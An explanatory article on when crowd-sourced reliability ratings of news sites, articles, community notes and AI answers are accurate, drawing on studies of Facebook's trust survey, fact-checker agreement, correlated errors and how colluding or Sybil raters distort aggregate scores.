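# Crowd-sourced reliability ratings: when they are accurate and how coordinated raters distort them

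## What crowd-sourced reliability ratings are and what can go wrong with them

Crowd-sourced reliability ratings are judgments that a platform or company collects from many people, most of them not experts, about how accurate or trustworthy something is. The platform or company combines them into one score and acts on it, for instance by moving a news site down a feed, putting a correction under a post or training an AI model.

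Suppose 1,000 people rate a news site from 1 (not at all trustworthy) to 5 (entirely trustworthy). Of these, 950 rate it independently and give it an average of 2, while the other 50 have agreed to give it a 5. Those 50 raise the mean from 2 to 2.15, which is probably harmless if the platform only wants to weed out the very worst sites. It matters more if a hundred other sites score between 2 and 2.15, because the site then passes all of them. The distortion is larger if the platform counts only people who have heard of the site. If just 100 of the independent raters have heard of it, and they also average 2, the 50 coordinated raters raise the mean to 3.

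A *rater* is a person or account that judges an *item*, such as a source, an article, a note attached to a post, a product, or an AI answer. A *reliability rating* is one rater's judgment of how accurate or trustworthy the item is, not how much the rater likes it. The *aggregate rating* is the single score that the platform computes from many raters' judgments of one item, most simply by taking the mean.

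Facebook tried something close to this in January 2018, when it announced that its News Feed would favour publications that users found trustworthy. BuzzFeed News' *This Is Facebook's News Survey* printed the full questionnaire. Its two questions were whether the user recognised a website and how much the user trusted it, on a five-step scale from "not at all" to "entirely". In tweets reproduced by Firstpost, Adam Mosseri, then head of News Feed, responded to the objection that people would game the survey by saying that nobody could opt in. Facebook drew a new random sample of users each day and used only their answers.

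Inviting raters at random gives some protection against coordinated rating. If anyone can rate, conspirators need only 50 accounts to submit 50 ratings. If the platform instead invites 1,000 of its million users at random, 50 conspirators would get an average of 0.05 places in the sample, and they would need about 50,000 accounts to get 50.

### Sources, articles and fame

A platform can ask people to rate whole sites or single articles. Epstein, Pennycook and Rand (2020), in *Will the crowd game the algorithm?*, point out that rating sites takes far less work, because there are fewer of them and their quality changes more slowly. Allen, Arechar and colleagues (2021), in *Scaling up fact-checking using the wisdom of crowds*, object that quality varies a good deal within one outlet, so a site score lets some false articles through and penalises some accurate ones. Lin, Lasser and colleagues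 (2023), in *High level of correspondence across different news domain quality rating sets*, mention that low-quality sites also reprint Associated Press copy. A rater could therefore be right to give such a site a low rating and one of its articles a high one.

Raters can also mistake a site's popularity, or mere familiarity, for reliability. Epstein and colleagues asked 984 Americans Facebook's two questions about 30 sites each, drawn from a pool of 89. Participants recognised about 30% of the sites they saw and overwhelmingly distrusted the rest. Recognition did not guarantee trust, since the sites they recognised received the full range of scores. Mainstream sites scored 0.74 points higher than hyper-partisan and fake-news sites on the five-point scale, but only 0.34 points higher after the analysis controlled for familiarity. Perhaps half of the apparent difference in quality is therefore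 tied to familiarity, although some sites may be well known because their journalism is good. The Reuters Institute's *Which Brands do we Trust and Why?* similarly warned that Facebook's plan may favour long-established brands over digital-born outlets that also produce good journalism.

Epstein and colleagues advise against counting only the ratings of people who know a site, because those who know a fake-news site are disproportionately those who believe it. As the opening case showed, this restriction also leaves fewer honest raters to offset any group of conspirators.

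### Choosing a benchmark

Nobody knows the correct reliability score, so researchers can't directly check whether a score of 2.15 is wrong. They instead compare the crowd's ratings with a substitute, most often the judgments of professional fact-checkers.

Fact-checkers often disagree with each other. Allen and colleagues had three fact-checkers research 207 articles that Facebook's systems had flagged for checking. Their accuracy ratings correlated at 0.62 on average, where 1 is perfect agreement, and at only 0.56 on political articles. The three gave the same verdict on 49.3% of the articles and three different verdicts on 8.7%. Experts who verified claims for *NewsBench* (2026), an evaluation of AI news reporting, also disagreed. Their agreement was 0.39 on Krippendorff's alpha, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. They mostly disagreed about how strictly to apply the standard, not about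 the facts. In one case, experts had passed as true a claim that "all restrictions" on Iran's missile programme had expired, when some remained.

A crowd whose ratings correlate with a fact-checker's at 0.62 agrees with that fact-checker about as well as a second fact-checker would, so the shortfall from a perfect correlation of 1 shouldn't be attributed entirely to the crowd.

Fact-checkers are also accused of bias. *Independent fact-checking organizations exhibit a departure from political neutrality* (2024) examined six organisations in the United States and India and found that all three American ones were highly critical of Donald Trump, with scores between −0.48 and −0.61 on a scale from −1 to 1. These scores alone cannot settle whether the checkers are biased, since a politician who makes more false statements will receive more negative fact-checks even from a neutral checker. They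 are still relevant to whether the public will accept fact-checks as the benchmark. Allen and colleagues cite a Poynter study in which 70% of Republicans, and half of Americans overall, thought fact-checkers were biased.

Experts agree somewhat more when they rate whole sites. Lin and colleagues compared six sets of expert ratings and found correlations between 0.32 and 0.86, which they interpreted as substantial agreement about how sites rank. But experts who rank sites similarly can still give the same site very different scores. On a scale from 0 to 1, the *Chicago Tribune* gets 0.92 from NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, and 0.58 from a group of professional fact-checkers. NewsGuard treats anything under 0.60 as generally failing basic standards, so the newspaper would pass with NewsGuard's score but fail with the fact-checkers' score.

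Later events sometimes show whether a report was accurate, without anyone having to rate it. If a site reports that a bank will close by Friday, readers can check on Friday. But most articles make no claim of that kind, and when one does, the answer arrives after the article has spread. Each outcome also tests only one claim, and a site that prints a baseless rumour may be right by luck, so it takes many outcomes to learn much about a source.

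A platform can also appoint a small panel it trusts and treat the panel's average rating as the truth. Averaging helps. In *Searching For or Reviewing Evidence Improves Crowdworkers’ Misinformation Judgments* (Resnick, Alfayez and colleagues, 2021), four experienced journalists rated 368 articles. One journalist's ratings correlated with another's at 0.65, while the mean of three correlated with the fourth's at 0.73. But averaging cannot remove an error that the whole panel shares. These journalists agreed more closely with liberal lay raters than with conservative ones, which could mean that the journalists leaned liberal or that the liberals in this pool were better at the task. Resnick and colleagues say their data cannot separate the two explanations, and they borrow the term "alloyed gold standard" for such a benchmark.

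Mark Zuckerberg said Facebook surveyed users because outside experts, as The Next Web quoted him, "would likely not solve the objectivity problem". A user survey does not solve it either, because somebody still has to decide which users to ask and what would count as evidence that they had answered well.

### Five causes of a wrong score

Resnick and colleagues offer a simple model of a single rating:

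judgment = truth + group offset + rater noise

*Rater noise* is random error. One rater misreads the headline, another is tired, and a third mixes up two sites with similar names. Some of these errors raise the rating and others lower it, so averaging removes most of them if they are independent.

The *group offset* is **shared bias**, an error that a whole group makes in the same direction. Recruiting more of the same people does not reduce it. In the part of the study where raters had to search for evidence first, the average ratings of two random groups of eighteen lay raters correlated at 0.94, while those of eighteen liberals and eighteen conservatives correlated at 0.88. The difference is small but systematic, and it can arise without dishonesty in either group. Shared bias can come from ignorance as easily as from ideology.

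The model leaves out raters who do not report what they think. In **strategic rating by individuals**, a person acting alone adjusts a rating because the score has consequences. Epstein and colleagues tested for this by telling half their participants that the results would go to Facebook and help decide which sites people saw. The gap between Democrats' and Republicans' ratings widened slightly. But the two sides shifted their ratings in opposite directions by about the same amount, and the politically balanced average matched fact-checkers' ratings about as well as it did among participants who weren't told (a correlation of 0.877, against 0.868). This cancelling depends on two sides of similar strength that both care about the item. If only one side had strong feelings about a site, its bias would not be cancelled. Participants were also answering a researcher's survey, and might have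 tried harder to influence the result if the platform itself had asked.

**Collusion** is an agreement among raters to serve a shared aim instead of rating honestly. *Detecting, Representing and Querying Collusion in Online Rating Systems* (2012) distinguishes it from unfair rating by individuals and notes that a product's owner or competitor usually plans it. Biased raters who act alone may cancel each other out, but colluders all push an item's rating in the same direction, at a time they choose. They may be real people who have one account each and have rated honestly for years.

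**Sybil accounts** are accounts that one actor controls and presents as separate people. The name comes from Douceur's *The Sybil Attack*, a paper about computer networks that rely on independent machines to check each other. Douceur distinguishes the *entity*, which acts, from the *identity*, which is all the system can detect. He argues that without a central authority to vouch for identities, one entity can pass itself off as several, except under assumptions too strict for any large system to meet.

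His arithmetic also applies to ratings. If a scoring rule can tolerate a fraction φ of hostile accounts, and each hostile person runs *g* of them, the rule tolerates only a fraction φ/*g* of hostile people. A rule that withstands 5% hostile accounts fails when one person in a thousand is hostile and runs 50 accounts. The 50 friends of the news site in the opening case could be accounts that one person created in an afternoon. An effective identity check would then remove 49 of them, but it would remove none if they were 50 real people who had agreed to coordinate their ratings.

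### Honest agreement and collusion can look the same

Suppose a site reports that a small town's hospital has closed. Within two hours, 50 accounts rate the article 1, while nearly everyone else rates it 4.

An article reports that a hospital has closed, and 50 people rate it false within a short time. The hospital may be open, and the raters may be residents who drove past it that morning and then saw the link a nurse posted in their group. Or the hospital may have closed, and the raters may be employees acting at the request of its owner, who is trying to sell the company. The scores and times are identical in both cases. *Detecting, Representing and Querying Collusion in Online Rating Systems* lists the usual indicators of collusion as similar scores on the same items, a shared time window and deviation from the majority. The residents would trigger all three, even though they are the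 only raters who know whether the hospital is open.

Ratings of other items might help, since accounts that always rate alike deserve suspicion, but neighbours also share many opinions. The residents did coordinate in the sense that they all came because of one post, but they didn't agree to give a particular answer regardless of what they believed. A platform can't see that difference from the scores alone, so it has to check other evidence, in this case whether the hospital is open. If it deletes the ratings without checking, it may lose the best information it had.

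The hospital's owner is using *suppression*, which means lowering the score of an item that deserves better. The news site's friends used *promotion*, which means raising an item's score above what it deserves.

The *contamination fraction* is the share of ratings or raters under the manipulator's control. Any figure for it needs a stated denominator. The news site's friends were 5% of all its raters and a third of those who had heard of it, but they would be only 0.005% of a platform with a million users. *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation* (2025) varied this fraction in a model of X's note system. When coordinated raters reached about 20%, they could block every helpful note of the kind they targeted without affecting other notes. Overall accuracy could therefore still look good after one side's helpful notes had disappeared.

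### Where platforms and developers use such ratings

**News ratings** are the clearest case because raters are asked directly about trust or accuracy. Researchers have also compared lay raters with fact-checkers on the same sites and articles.

**Marketplace reviews**, on services such as Amazon and Yelp, affect sellers' income, so a seller gains from promoting its own product and suppressing a rival's. *A Survey of Attack and Defense Techniques for Reputation Systems*, by Hoffman, Zage and Nita-Rotaru, covers the broader category of reputation systems, in which parties who may never have met give each other numerical trust ratings.

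Community Notes began on X. Users write short notes that add context to misleading posts, and other users rate them. A note appears publicly only if people who usually disagree with each other support it, a requirement known as bridging. *Gaming Consensus* (Selvam, Baxter and colleagues, 2026) reports that Meta, TikTok and Google now run similar systems, and that 7.9% of the 1.85 million notes in X's data up to January 2025 had the status "helpful".

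**Preference comparisons** are judgments that one AI answer is better than another. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers use these judgments to train a reward model that predicts which answers people will prefer, then train the AI system to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. The answer a rater finds more pleasing is not necessarily the more accurate one, so these comparisons are an uncertain measure of reliability even when nobody is manipulating them.

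## Why averaging many raters works, and how shared errors undo it

News ratings, product reviews, notes and preference comparisons all rely on the expectation that the combined judgment of many non-experts will be more accurate than most of their individual judgments. In the classic example, from 1907, Francis Galton analysed guesses of an ox's weight from a contest at a country fair and found that their average was close to the true weight. *Self-serving incentives impair collective decisions by increasing conformity* gives the usual explanation, that individual errors cancel if they are independent and symmetrical around the right answer.

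The argument for averaging reliability ratings assumes that each rater is right more often than a coin toss would be; that raters' errors are independent, so one rater's mistake does not make another's more likely; and that raters have no shared bias. All three assumptions can fail even when every rater is honest.

### Condorcet's jury theorem

The Marquis de Condorcet made the argument precise in 1785. Suppose each rater decides whether an article is accurate, and the platform adopts the majority's answer. The version in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) assumes that every rater has the same probability *p* of being right, that *p* is above one half, and that the raters are right or wrong independently. As the number of raters grows (counting only odd numbers, to avoid ties), the majority becomes more likely to be right, and its chance of being right approaches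 certainty.

A large group of raters can be accurate even when each rater is only slightly better than chance. If each rater is independently right with probability 0.55, a majority of 11 raters is right about 63% of the time, a majority of 101 about 84%, and a majority of 1,001 about 99.9%.

If *p* falls below one half, the same arithmetic makes larger crowds less accurate. When each rater is right with probability 0.45, a majority of 101 is right only 16% of the time and a majority of 1,001 less than 0.1% of the time, so the platform would do better to ask one person. *p* could fall this low for a fabricated story that copies the style of a real newspaper, or for a true story that sounds absurd.

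Real raters also differ in ability. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that a very large crowd can still be almost certain to reach the right answer if its members are competent on average, even when many of them are not. But adding raters no longer always improves accuracy, because the new ones may be less competent than those already there. A platform can avoid this problem by drawing each sample at random from the same population, because a larger sample then has the same average ability as a smaller one.

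### Raters who never meet can still make the same mistake

A secret ballot stops raters from influencing each other, but it does not make them independent. If they have all seen the same misleading photograph, they will tend to be wrong together. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls such shared influences common causes, which include shared evidence, shared concepts and even the heat of the room.

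Suppose the available evidence is helpful for three articles in four, and each rater judges those articles correctly with probability 0.6. For the fourth article the evidence is misleading, and the probability is 0.4. Each rater is still right 55% of the time overall, just as before. But the majority of 101 raters is now right only 74% of the time, down from 84%, and adding raters cannot raise this above 75%, because a large crowd gets nearly all the helpful cases right and nearly all the misleading ones wrong. More generally, a crowd's accuracy approaches the share of cases in which the evidence is helpful, plus half the share in which it is neither helpful nor misleading.

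Copying does more damage. In a model that the encyclopedia credits to Boland and colleagues, the other raters each copy a single opinion leader with some probability. Suppose there are 101 raters, each of whom would be right with probability 0.55 on their own, and 100 of them copy the leader one time in five. The majority is then right about 59% of the time. The crowd has lost most of its advantage over a single rater, even though the 100 still judge for themselves four times in five.

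### How much information a correlated crowd carries

The same problem affects ratings on a scale. Let σ² be the variance of one rater's error, and let ρ (rho) be the correlation between the errors of any two raters. If ρ is positive, then on an item that one rater overrates, another rater will probably overrate it too. The variance of the mean of *n* ratings is

σ² × [1/*n* + ρ(1 − 1/*n*)]

The formula comes from the variance of a sum of *n* ratings, which adds up *n* variances of σ² and *n*(*n* − 1) covariances of ρσ². Dividing the sum by *n* to get the mean divides its variance by *n*².

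If the raters' errors are independent, ρ is zero and the variance approaches zero as *n* grows. If ρ is positive, the variance can't fall below ρσ². With ρ = 0.1 and 1,000 raters, the bracket comes to 0.001 + 0.0999, or about 0.101. Ten independent raters would give 0.1, so the 1,000 ratings are only about as informative as those 10.

| Raters | Equivalent independent raters if ρ = 0.01 | Equivalent independent raters if ρ = 0.1 |
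|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9.2 | 5.3 |
| 100 | 50 | 9.2 |
| 1,000 | 91 | 9.9 |
| 10,000 | 99 | 10.0 |

A correlation of 0.1 between raters' errors would be hard to notice in any one pair, but it means that going from 100 raters to 10,000 barely makes the average more accurate. A platform in this position would gain more from adding raters who make different mistakes, for instance because they read different newspapers, than from adding more raters like the ones it has.

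The formula covers shared errors that vary from item to item. It does not include a constant bias, such as a habit of rating every site 0.3 points too high. That bias does not change the ranking of sites, but it matters if the platform applies a fixed cut-off.

### Better individuals, same crowd

A second formula helps to explain what happens when raters see each other's answers:

squared error of the crowd's mean = average squared error of the individuals − variance of their estimates

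Suppose a site deserves a 2 and three people rate it 1, 3 and 5. Their squared errors are 1, 1 and 9, which average 3.67. The ratings have a mean of 3 and a variance of 2.67. The crowd's squared error is the average squared error minus the variance, or 3.67 − 2.67 = 1. This matches the error calculated directly, since the mean is one point too high.

Now suppose the three raters see each other's ratings and all settle on 3. The average individual squared error falls from 3.67 to 1, so the raters are much closer to the truth on average. The crowd's mean is still 3, so its error hasn't changed. But the variance has fallen to zero, and an observer no longer sees the disagreement that was the only sign the answer was uncertain.

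The identity holds for any set of numbers, including ratings from people who copied each other or lied. It guarantees that the squared error of the mean is no larger than the average squared error of the individual ratings, but the mean can still be inaccurate. The identity also gives no reason to add variety for its own sake, because wild guesses increase the individual errors as well as the variance.

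### Experiments on seeing other people's estimates

Lorenz, Rauhut and colleagues (2011), in *How social influence can undermine the wisdom of crowd effect*, tested this on 144 students in Zurich. Groups of twelve answered six factual questions, such as how many murders Switzerland had registered in 2006. The students sat in separate cubicles, gave five estimates for each question, and earned money only for estimates close to the truth. Between estimates, they learned nothing about the others' answers on two questions, saw the group's average on two, and saw everyone's estimates on the remaining two.

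When students could see other answers, their estimates converged strongly, but the group's error did not fall significantly. The truth also lay closer to the edge of the range of answers. The researchers scored each group from 6, when the truth lay between the two middle estimates, to 0, when it lay outside the range. Seeing other answers lowered this score by about one point. Students still became more confident than they did in the control condition.

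The students' raw estimates were poorly suited to simple averaging to begin with. Their mean guess for Switzerland's population density was 2,644 people per square kilometre, against a true figure of 184, because a few enormous guesses outweighed many low ones. Lorenz and colleagues therefore measured the group's error on a logarithmic scale, which reduces the weight of such guesses. This problem matters less for ratings from 1 to 5, which can't be wrong by a factor of fourteen, but the convergence also applies to ratings.

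Farrell (2011), in *Social influence benefits the wisdom of individuals in the crowd*, objected that exchanging information had helped the students, because their individual answers improved. Rauhut (2011), replying for the original team in *Reply to Farrell*, accepted this and pointed out that it follows from the identity, since the average individual error must fall if the variance falls while the group's error stays constant. Seeing the others' estimates helps a student who wants a better answer, but a platform that wants to combine the estimates gains nothing and might mistake the agreement for evidence.

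Others doubted that the group's error stays constant. *The power of social influence on estimation accuracy* (2014) cites earlier work on structured forecasting, in which people answer privately, receive feedback about the group and answer again. In that work, feedback in the form of statistics or arguments improved accuracy.

*The Network Dynamics of Social Influence in the Wisdom of Crowds* (Becker, Brackbill and Centola, 2017) provides the most detailed counter-evidence. The researchers put people into online groups of 40 and asked them to estimate quantities such as the calories in a meal or the share of a crowd wearing hats. Each person answered alone, then revised twice after seeing the average answer of the people they were connected to. In thirteen groups everyone had four connections, so nobody had more influence than anyone else. People in eight control groups revised their answers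 without seeing anyone else's.

In the equal networks, the error of the group's mean fell from 0.70 to 0.62 standard deviations of the initial answers, and it fell in 12 of the 13 groups. In the control groups, it fell only from 0.69 to 0.68. The average error of individuals in the equal networks fell much more than the error of the group's mean, from 0.99 to 0.76.

The group improved because people whose answers were further from the truth changed them more, even after the analysis allowed for how far their answers were from their neighbours'. The more accurate people changed less and drew the others' answers towards their own. In *Reply to Bruggeman* (2017), Becker and colleagues state that, in their simulations, the group's mean can improve when more accurate people give more weight to their own estimates.

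Thirteen further groups had a star-shaped network, in which one person was connected to all 39 others, who were connected only to that person. The group's error fell from 0.56 to 0.32 when the central person's estimate was on the same side of the group's mean as the truth, and rose from 0.84 to 1.01 when it was on the opposite side. Nobody could have chosen a reliable central person from past performance, because accuracy on one kind of question was almost uncorrelated with accuracy on another (0.04 for counts and 0.03 for percentages).

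Lorenz and colleagues found no significant gain, and unequal influence can't explain this, since each of their students also counted equally in the displayed average. They attributed a slight decline in their groups' errors to their choice of questions, because the displayed average was usually too high and happened to pull low estimates up towards the truth.

The gain did not appear when Becker (2018), in a dissertation also titled *The Network Dynamics Of Social Influence In The Wisdom Of Crowds*, repeated the test with financial forecasts. Individuals became more accurate, but the groups converged on the average of their independent forecasts. Becker acknowledges that an effect may have been too weak to detect among noisy forecasts.

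*Effects of Social Influence on the Wisdom of Crowds* (2012) offers a way to reconcile these results. In its mathematical model, social influence can help or harm, depending on how diverse and accurate the group was at the start. That seems right, and it limits what a platform can expect from social influence. When the group's mean improved at all, the gain was modest and depended on the accurate people being less willing to change their answers.

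### What one early vote can do

Laboratory groups see each other's answers because a researcher arranges it, but most rating sites routinely show people the current score before they rate. Muchnik, Aral and Taylor, in *Social influence bias* (2013), measured the effect of seeing the score on a news site where users post comments and vote them up or down. The site was kept anonymous for legal reasons, but MIT News' *How online ratings affect your judgment* describes it as similar to Reddit. Over five months, the researchers randomly altered the ratings of 101,281 comments, starting some with an up-vote and others with a down-vote.

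In a *Science* paper on social influence bias, Taylor (2013) reports that an artificial up-vote made positive ratings 32% more likely and raised comments' final scores by 25%. The researchers assigned the votes at random, so the favoured comments were no better on average than the rest, and the whole increase was error.

Down-votes had no such lasting effect. Some users followed them, others voted the comment back up, and the two responses cancelled out in the long run. On this site, it was therefore easier to promote a comment with a single early vote than to suppress one. This may not hold elsewhere, since these users tended to vote comments up anyway.

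An early vote could raise a score by changing people's opinions or by attracting a different set of voters. Taylor reports that the manipulated votes increased voting, but the team found little evidence that they attracted unusually positive people. Users of the same type gave a larger share of up-votes when they saw a manipulated score, so at least part of the effect was a change of opinion. The votes did not measure reliability, since people may vote for a comment because it is funny. The experiment therefore can't show how strongly a visible score affects people who are asked about accuracy.

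### What this means for manipulation

Colluders are raters whose errors are perfectly correlated. The fiftieth colluder's rating therefore adds no information to the first one's, but a simple mean gives both the same weight.

In Condorcet's example, the majority of 101 raters, each with a 0.55 probability of being right, was right about 84% of the time. If ten of them agree to give the wrong answer, the majority is right only if at least 51 of the other 91 are, which happens about 46% of the time. A larger crowd with about the same share of colluders does worse. With 100 colluders among 1,001 raters, the majority is right about 37% of the time, because at least 501 of the 901 honest raters must be right, and on average only about 496 are.

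Recruiting more raters in the same proportions makes the majority less reliable when the contamination fraction is above 1 − 1/(2*p*), where *p* is the probability that an honest rater is right. This threshold is about 9% when *p* is 0.55 and about 29% when *p* is 0.7. A crowd's resistance to collusion therefore depends partly on how accurate its honest raters are.

Colluders can also influence honest raters without contacting them if the running score is visible. The news site's 50 friends raised its mean from 2 to 2.15 when the other 950 raters judged independently. If each honest rater instead gives a rating halfway between their own opinion and the displayed mean, the mean settles at 2.29, so the same 50 accounts have almost twice the effect.

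Deleting the colluders' ratings does not undo this, because the honest raters now average 2.14, which still places the site above most of the hundred competitors that score between 2 and 2.15. To repair the score, the platform would need to know how each honest person would have rated the site without the manipulation.

The assumption that raters move halfway is illustrative, and real raters might move less. The equal networks of Becker and colleagues benefited because accurate people held firm and inaccurate people moved. Even then, colluders reverse that condition, because they are inaccurate on purpose and never move.

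Persistence of this kind can be powerful when there is no independent fact to check. *Enhancing the Cohesion and Influence of Minority Opinions Through Clustering* cites an experiment in which committed minorities of about 20% overturned the names that groups of 20 to 30 people had settled on for a picture. Any name is right if everyone uses it, but people who rate a news report can have independent evidence about it, so the 20% figure shouldn't be read as a threshold for reliability ratings.

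Some people will try to change a visible average just to see it move. Lorenz and colleagues had to remove four estimates that they called "fun moves", some of them absurdly high numbers that students had entered to see how far the group's mean would rise, though they earned nothing by doing so. The median would have barely moved, but showing the median instead would not have stopped honest raters from following the score they saw.

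The simplest precaution is to hide the running score from each person until they have submitted a rating. This takes little effort and keeps colluders from using the score to influence others. But it can't make honest raters independent if they have all read the same misleading post beforehand.

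## How well ordinary people rate news sources and articles

People who support the same party or get their news from the same places may also make the same mistakes about which outlets deserve trust. If so, adding raters helps little, as the correlated-error formula implies. When Facebook announced its survey in January 2018, David Rand, a psychologist then at Yale, expected lay ratings of news to fail. According to Nieman Lab's *Crowdsourcing trusted news sources can work* (2018), he began listing his objections for a reporter, then realised he could test the idea.

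He and Gordon Pennycook published the results in 2019 as *Fighting misinformation on social media using crowdsourced judgments of news source quality*. They surveyed 1,010 Americans on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, and 970 through Lucid, a survey firm whose samples match the US population on age, gender, ethnicity and region. Participants answered Facebook's two questions about 60 websites. In the first survey, these were 20 mainstream outlets, 20 hyper-partisan sites such as Breitbart and Daily Kos, and 20 sites that had published fake news.

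In Pennycook and Rand's surveys, Democrats trusted most mainstream outlets more than Republicans did, but both parties trusted mainstream outlets more than hyper-partisan or fake-news sites. When Pennycook and Rand gave the two parties equal weight, every mainstream outlet scored higher than every site in the other two groups, with one exception in the first survey. Eight professional fact-checkers also rated the sites, and their ratings correlated at 0.90 with the equally weighted ratings from the public.

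That figure is so high because neither group trusts the hyper-partisan and fake-news sites, as Rand explains in Walsh's *Crowdsourced ratings of online news quality may actually work*. Nieman Lab quotes a similar caution from the paper and adds that the two groups disagreed much more about mainstream outlets. Ratings of two very different kinds of site can correlate strongly even if the raters agree only on which kind is more trustworthy. Suppose two panels agree about which 20 of 60 sites are mainstream, but otherwise order the sites at random within each kind. If the gap between the kinds is four times the spread within them, the panels' ratings still correlate at 0.78. The survey is therefore good evidence that a crowd can pick out the worst sites, but much weaker evidence that it can rank the better ones.

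### Why balancing by party changes the score

To balance a score politically, the platform averages the ratings within each party, then averages the two results. This gives the parties equal influence, however many of their members took part. MIT News' *Want to squelch fake news?* reports the average trust ratings in the first two columns below, which come from one of the surveys and use a scale from 1 to 5. The last two columns show the score from a balanced crowd and from one where 80% of the raters are Democrats.

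| | Democrats | Republicans | Balanced score | Score if 80% are Democrats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mainstream outlets | 2.9 | 2.3 | 2.60 | 2.78 |
| Fox News | 2.4 | 3.2 | 2.80 | 2.56 |
| Hyper-partisan sites | 1.8 | 1.8 | 1.80 | 1.80 |
| Fake-news sites | 1.9 | 1.7 | 1.80 | 1.86 |

Fox News scores above the average mainstream outlet in the balanced crowd, but below it once Democrats make up more than about 64% of the raters. The fake-news sites' scores barely change because the parties agree about them, so balancing matters most for outlets the parties disagree about.

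The balanced score is not necessarily more accurate, because balancing removes partisan bias only if the two parties err by the same amount in opposite directions. If mainstream outlets deserved 2.9, the balanced score would be 0.3 too low. In the later experiment by Epstein and colleagues, among participants who knew of no consequences, Democrats' ratings correlated with fact-checkers' ratings at 0.884, Republicans' at 0.726, and the balanced ratings at 0.868. Balancing therefore slightly reduced accuracy as measured against fact-checkers, but it gives the platform a score that critics can't easily dismiss as the opinion of one party.

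Balancing also makes the average rating less precise. In a crowd of 80 Democrats and 20 Republicans, each Republican's rating counts four times as much as each Democrat's. If everyone's ratings are equally noisy, the balanced average is only as precise as that of 64 equally weighted raters. And if the platform relies on people to report their own party, a manipulator can quadruple an account's influence by claiming to be a Republican.

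### Reputable sites that few people know

Facebook planned to discard the trust ratings of people who did not recognise a site. Pennycook and Rand found that this would have removed much of the crowd's ability to tell good sites from bad. In their working paper, *Crowdsourcing Judgments of News Source Quality*, 30% of the mainstream sites scored below the most trusted fake-news site without those ratings. People usually distrust sites they have never heard of, so discarding their ratings removes justified distrust of fake-news sites.

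Ordinary people misjudge careful outlets that are new or serve a small audience. Rand told Nieman Lab that the choice is between keeping out bad sites along with some good ones and letting in good sites along with many bad ones. He preferred to show people a random sample of a site's articles before they rate it, which is slower and costs more. This would also help with fake sites whose names resemble those of real ones. Epstein and colleagues suggest having people rate articles without knowing who published them, and having the platform average those ratings into a score for the site. A careful but unknown outlet would then get credit for its articles.

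### Single articles

That remedy works only if lay people can judge articles. Allen and colleagues tested this on articles that a platform might need to check. Facebook gave them 796 links its systems had flagged because they concerned civic or health topics, looked likely to be misleading, or were spreading widely. The researchers dropped dead links and articles whose headline and opening sentence made no factual claim, then drew 207 at random from the rest.

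The 1,128 lay raters, recruited on Mechanical Turk, judged 20 articles each. They saw only the headline and opening sentence, and half of them also saw the publisher's name. A rating took about 36 seconds, while the three fact-checkers could spend up to half an hour researching an article.

When raters saw the publisher's name, the average rating of a politically balanced crowd of eight correlated at 0.58 with the average of the three fact-checkers. The fact-checkers' individual ratings correlated with each other at 0.62, which was not significantly higher. When raters didn't see the name, the crowd needed 12 people to come as close. Allen and colleagues conclude that about ten raters are enough, at roughly $0.90 per article. With 22 raters who saw the publisher's name, the correlation rose to 0.66, significantly above the fact-checkers' 0.62.

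The comparison somewhat favours the crowd. The crowd is compared with the mean of three fact-checkers, while each fact-checker is compared with only one other, and correlations with a mean tend to be higher because averaging cancels some individual errors. If the fact-checkers correlate with each other at 0.62, a correlation of 0.66 with their mean corresponds to about 0.57 with any one of them. For the crowd of eight, 0.58 corresponds to about 0.50. When both are compared with one fact-checker, the crowd comes close to the accuracy of a single fact-checker but probably does not match it.

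Matching a single fact-checker is not a very demanding standard, either. The three fact-checkers rated 20 articles as a trial, and when they differed substantially, the researchers had them discuss why. Their disagreements were reasoned rather than careless. Even on non-political articles, their ratings correlated at only 0.69. Ratings within a second panel, of four journalists, correlated at 0.67, but the two panels' average ratings correlated at 0.81. A platform that relies on one professional's verdict therefore also takes a sizeable risk.

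Allen and colleagues also tested whether the crowd could separate articles that most of the fact-checkers called true from the rest. Given one article of each kind, a crowd of 26 that saw the publisher's name rated the true one higher 86% of the time. It did so at least 90% of the time for articles on which all three fact-checkers agreed, and between 74% and 78% of the time for those on which they disagreed. Individual raters often misjudged headlines even when their average was good.

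Raters with more political knowledge or a stronger habit of analytic thinking agreed more with the fact-checkers. A crowd of 26 such raters did not do significantly better than a mixed crowd, but only about half as many of them were needed to match the level of agreement among the fact-checkers.

A crowd can also agree with one kind of expert more than another. In *Investigating Differences in Crowdsourced News Credibility Assessment* (2020), Bhuiyan, Zhang and colleagues had journalism students and freelance workers rate 50 articles about climate and the environment. The average rating from about 15 people in either group correlated at 0.9 with the ratings of three journalists, but at 0.7 with those of three climate scientists. The scientists looked mainly at evidence and accuracy, while the journalists gave more weight to the publication's reputation, which lay people can judge more easily.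 A crowd that agrees closely with journalists may therefore still miss a scientific mistake in a reputable publication.

### A less favourable result from fresh articles

*Moderating with the Mob* (Godel, Sanderson and colleagues, 2021) came to a less encouraging conclusion. The team collected 12,883 evaluations of 135 popular stories within 72 hours of publication. According to team members Sanderson and Tucker in *A Modest Ox* (2021), each day they took the most popular article from each of three groups of low-quality sites (left-leaning, right-leaning and non-aligned) and sent each one to fact-checkers and about 90 ordinary Americans.

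The researchers treated the fact-checkers' most common verdict as correct. An individual fact-checker agreed with the most common verdict of the others 72.8% of the time. A crowd's most common answer was correct less than 63% of the time, or up to 64% if every member had high political knowledge. Some machine-learning methods for combining the crowd's answers reached 68%, on a set of articles where fact-checkers scored 69.4%. Fact-checkers therefore beat the crowd by about ten points when it used simple voting, but by only one or two when the best machine-learning methods combined its answers.

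Sanderson and Tucker point to several differences from the study by Allen and colleagues:

- **Choice of articles.** All of theirs came from low-quality sites, while Facebook's list also included mainstream ones. In unpublished work, they find that people judge mainstream articles better.
- **Age of the stories.** Many of Facebook's articles were months or years old, so other outlets had had time to establish the facts.
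- **Amount of text.** Their raters received the full article instead of the headline and opening sentence.

The choice of articles clearly matters. When Allen and colleagues applied their method to headlines that researchers had picked, the crowd did substantially better than on Facebook's list. The evidence on whether a claim's age matters is less clear. In Roitero, Soprano and colleagues' *Can the crowd judge truthfulness?* (2021), crowd workers accurately judged very recent statements about COVID-19. But those workers had to supply evidence for their answers, and searching for it may have made up for the lack of published corrections.

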